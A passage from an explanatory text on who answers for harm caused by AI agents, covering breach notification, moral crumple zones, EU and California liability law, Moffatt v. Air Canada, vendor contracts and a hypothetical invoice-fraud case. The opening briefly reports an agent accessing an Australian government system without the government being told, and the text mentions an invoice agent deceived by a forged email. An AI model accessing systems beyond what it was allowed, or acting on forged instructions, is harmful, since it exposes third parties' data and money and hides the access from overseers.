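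Between June and August, a reviewer of the agent's logs or an Australian official checking the system's own records could have found the access. The official had less reason to look, since nobody had told the government that an agent had accessed the system. From August, OpenAI's staff could have told the government. Until they did, Australian officials could not investigate or secure the files unless they had noticed the access themselves.

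OpenAI may have needed time to establish what had happened, and a hasty report can be wrong. But a company can send a short first notice and add details later. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and may supply further information in phases. A notice lets the people affected limit the consequences, though it cannot undo the reading of a file.

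The invoice company should likewise decide beforehand whom to notify and who will notify them. If the agent pays a false account in Halden's name, the clerk should call Halden the same day, because the fraudster may be writing to its other customers. If the agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to another, the first supplier also needs to know. The agent owner shouldn't decide whether to send these notices, because the owner has a reason to wait. Each notice should go out within a day unless a director delays it and records why.

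## Who answers for an approved action that does harm

Suppose the accounts clerk had approved the new bank account for Halden Packaging on Monday, and the clerk's company had paid $80,000 into it on Thursday. The account belonged to a fraudster, and the bank recovered none of the money. The question of who was responsible can mean at least four things.

| What is at issue | What it depends on | In the Halden case |
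|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | The company's authority matrix | The clerk could approve or reject the change |
| Duty to check | The approver's job and instructions | She had to phone Halden on the number on file |
| Blame for the error | What she could reasonably have done | Unknown until someone finds out what she saw and how much time she had |
| Liability to pay | Law and contracts | The company, which normally still owes Halden $80,000 |

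Blame and the duty to pay often fall on different parties. Employers generally have to compensate outsiders for their employees' mistakes at work, so the clerk can be to blame without paying, and the company may have to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong. The two are easy to confuse because the log of the approval contains only one name.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

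One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

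Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error". The presidential commission found systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

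A clerk who approves a request that reads only "Update supplier record 318?" is in a similar position. Her click helped cause the loss, and it is also the easiest cause to find.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault. Also, by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. A company can learn from this by finding out what the clerk saw before it says whose mistake it was.

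Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. Her concept also doesn't determine how much blame an operator deserves, and even a junior clerk may deserve most of it if she ignored a clear warning.

### Tracing the harm to someone who could have prevented it

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in 2018, in work that began with autonomous weapons. One of their conditions for meaningful human control is that a system's actions trace back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must have been in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

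The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The same could happen with the invoice agent. The vendor's engineers may know that a convincing email can deceive it, but assume that customers will check. The clerk may know that she will have to answer for the change, but believe the agent has already verified the sender. Someone at the company, probably the agent owner, therefore has to learn about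 the weakness and accept responsibility for dealing with it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check feasible. If the clerk realises in March that she has no time to phone suppliers and tells nobody, she is partly responsible for a fraud in June because she stayed silent. If she tells the finance controller and nothing changes, much of that responsibility passes to the controller.

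Applying the condition can identify people missing from the log. But one suitable person is enough to meet it, and it includes no rule for dividing the blame when several people qualify.

### Duties and compensation in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, not on the employee who oversees it. Regulators can fine organisations for breaches, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation.

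The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to claim damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this leaves with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and notes that recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate. Lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

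According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts presume causation in favour of people harmed by AI, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk system if this endangers life or safety. Whoever failed to provide the oversight can be prosecuted, which is roughly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, where a person with little control over the system takes the blame.

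The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this includes software supplied as a cloud service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

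Suppose a clinic uses an agent to adjust patients' medication. A defect leads the agent to propose a dangerous dose, a nurse approves it, and the patient is injured. Under Article 13, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to a third party's act or omission, which seems to include the nurse's approval. Article 15 also prevents the manufacturer from limiting the patient's claim by contract. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law.

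Other companies can be liable too. A firm that sells the agent under its own name counts as its manufacturer. So does a firm that substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut that presumption. A vendor without usable logs might therefore struggle to defend itself.

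The invoice company can't claim compensation under the Directive, because only natural persons have that right. They can claim only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. A sole trader is a natural person, but money paid to a fraudster probably doesn't count as damaged property.

Member states also have to write the Directive into national law, and some were late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting on a similar change and expects to report in late 2027.

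### Blaming the machine in California and Canada

Under California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with this argument, so the law mainly prevents a future problem.

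Business groups feared that the draft would also keep out evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and who else was at fault. The final law expressly allows such evidence. If the invoice company sued its vendor in California, the vendor couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it could argue that the clerk was at fault for approving the change.

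The committee's example of an attempted defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but a page linked in the same answer ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the discount.

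Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

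The decision is sensible, but it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms it never produced and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal found negligence, so the decision doesn't show that a company is liable whenever its software makes a mistake.

Moffatt's case also concerned wrong information, and no employee had approved it. Courts may treat an approved action differently. Approval could strengthen the case against a company, because an employee adopted the agent's proposal, or weaken it, because the approval gate is evidence of reasonable care. It is also unclear when an agent that acts on a forged email counts as defective. The EU Directive asks whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts have yet to apply that test to such an agent. Liability for harm during testing is also unsettled,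 since the Directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

### How contracts divide the loss

Between the invoice company and its vendor, the contract will probably matter more than any of these laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. Software contracts commonly exclude some kinds of loss and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees.

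Suppose the company pays $12,000 a year for the agent, and a court finds the vendor 40% responsible for the $80,000 loss. Without a cap on its liability, the vendor would owe $32,000. The company would bear the other $48,000, which includes the clerk's share because she is its employee. A cap of one year's fees would reduce what the vendor owes to $12,000 and raise the company's loss to $68,000.

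The vendor may also deny that its product failed, since the agent held the change for approval and a person approved it. Elish describes the same problem with autopilots. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot has failed under those standards. A company can guard against this argument with a contract that specifies what an approval request must show and treats missing or false information as a product fault.

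IMDA advises companies to settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts with vendors. If gaps remain, the company should reconsider whether it can accept the risk of using the agent. Matheson advises life science businesses to establish who can change each safety-critical part of the software, who reviews its performance and who decides on a remedy when something goes wrong. Contracts should also give access to the information needed for an investigation. Without the vendor's logs, the invoice company might be unable to prove that the agent had altered a supplier's phone number.

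A firm of 200 people may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can then reduce its exposure by setting lower payment limits or buying insurance. Some policies exclude payments that a deceived employee approves, so the firm should check that its policy covers them.

### The clerk's case with different facts

In the simplest version of the Halden case, the clerk had a clear request, half an hour to check it, and the freedom to refuse without penalty. Instead of phoning Halden, she copied the account number from the email into the box. Most of the blame is hers, although the people who designed the check should have expected this shortcut. Different facts would put more of the blame on others.

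| What was different | Who takes more of the blame | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Time: the controller expected her to clear sixty such requests that afternoon | Controller | Sixty calls of six minutes each would take six hours |
| Information: the agent owner had shortened the request to "Update supplier record 318?" | Agent owner | She couldn't see that it changed a bank account |
| Authority: she rejected the change, but the controller had given himself the power to overrule her and used it | Controller | She refused, and her refusal had no effect |
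| Penalties: the directors had approved a bonus scheme that cost her $200 for each rejection | The company, through its directors | They made refusing expensive for her |
| A hidden fault: she phoned the number on file, but the agent had replaced it with the fraudster's because of a fault the vendor had concealed | Vendor | She made the required check, and the company couldn't have known that it was useless |

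Blame rarely shifts entirely to someone else. If the clerk with sixty requests could have left some until the next day, approving them unread was still partly her choice. The threat of dismissal excuses more than the threat of losing $200. If an agent owner shortened the request because the vendor's software couldn't display more, the vendor shares the blame, but the owner should have noticed the problem before launch.

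The company can judge the clerk's share of the responsibility by considering whether another competent clerk would probably have approved the same request in the same conditions. To test this, it can give a few suitable colleagues a similar forged request with the same time limit. If most of them approve it, replacing the clerk would not prevent the next fraud.

In all five versions, the company normally still owes Halden, but the amount it can recover differs. It has a much better claim against a vendor that concealed a fault, and in some countries a liability cap doesn't protect a vendor that did so deliberately. The company has no such claim when its own controller set an impossible workload.

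### Whether less blame makes approvers careless

A manager might object that a clerk who expects no blame will stop phoning suppliers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee similarly argues that legal immunity discourages careful planning and action. The objection also has some experimental support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

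But a company can hold the clerk accountable in this sense, by requiring her to justify her performance, without making her pay or dismissing her for an honest mistake. Blame can also improve only what she controls. It might persuade her to make the call if she has half an hour, but it won't help if she has sixty requests and lacks the six hours she needs to handle them.

Fear of blame can also make people slow to report a mistake. If the clerk realises on Thursday afternoon that the account was false, the bank may still be able to stop the payment, but she may hesitate to tell anyone. US aviation has partly solved this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify. The company could similarly promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported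 the same day, though this wouldn't protect a clerk who recorded a phone call she never made.

Whether such a promise reduces losses depends on how people respond to it. Suppose one fraudulent request for $80,000 arrives each year, the clerk catches 80% of such requests, and the bank recovers 20% of the money that goes out. The average annual loss is $12,800. If the promise made her slightly less careful, so that she caught 75%, but faster reporting raised the recovery rate to 50%, the loss would fall to $10,000. If the recovery rate rose only to 30%, the loss would instead rise to $14,000.

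The committee's argument about immunity also applies to managers. If the clerk takes the blame for every bad approval, the controller has less reason to reduce the clerk's workload, and the agent owner has less reason to improve the approval requests. Green's proposal that institutions justify their oversight in advance would also put pressure on the controller and the agent owner. Holding them responsible for the conditions they set is more likely to prevent another loss than punishing a clerk who had no time to assess the request.
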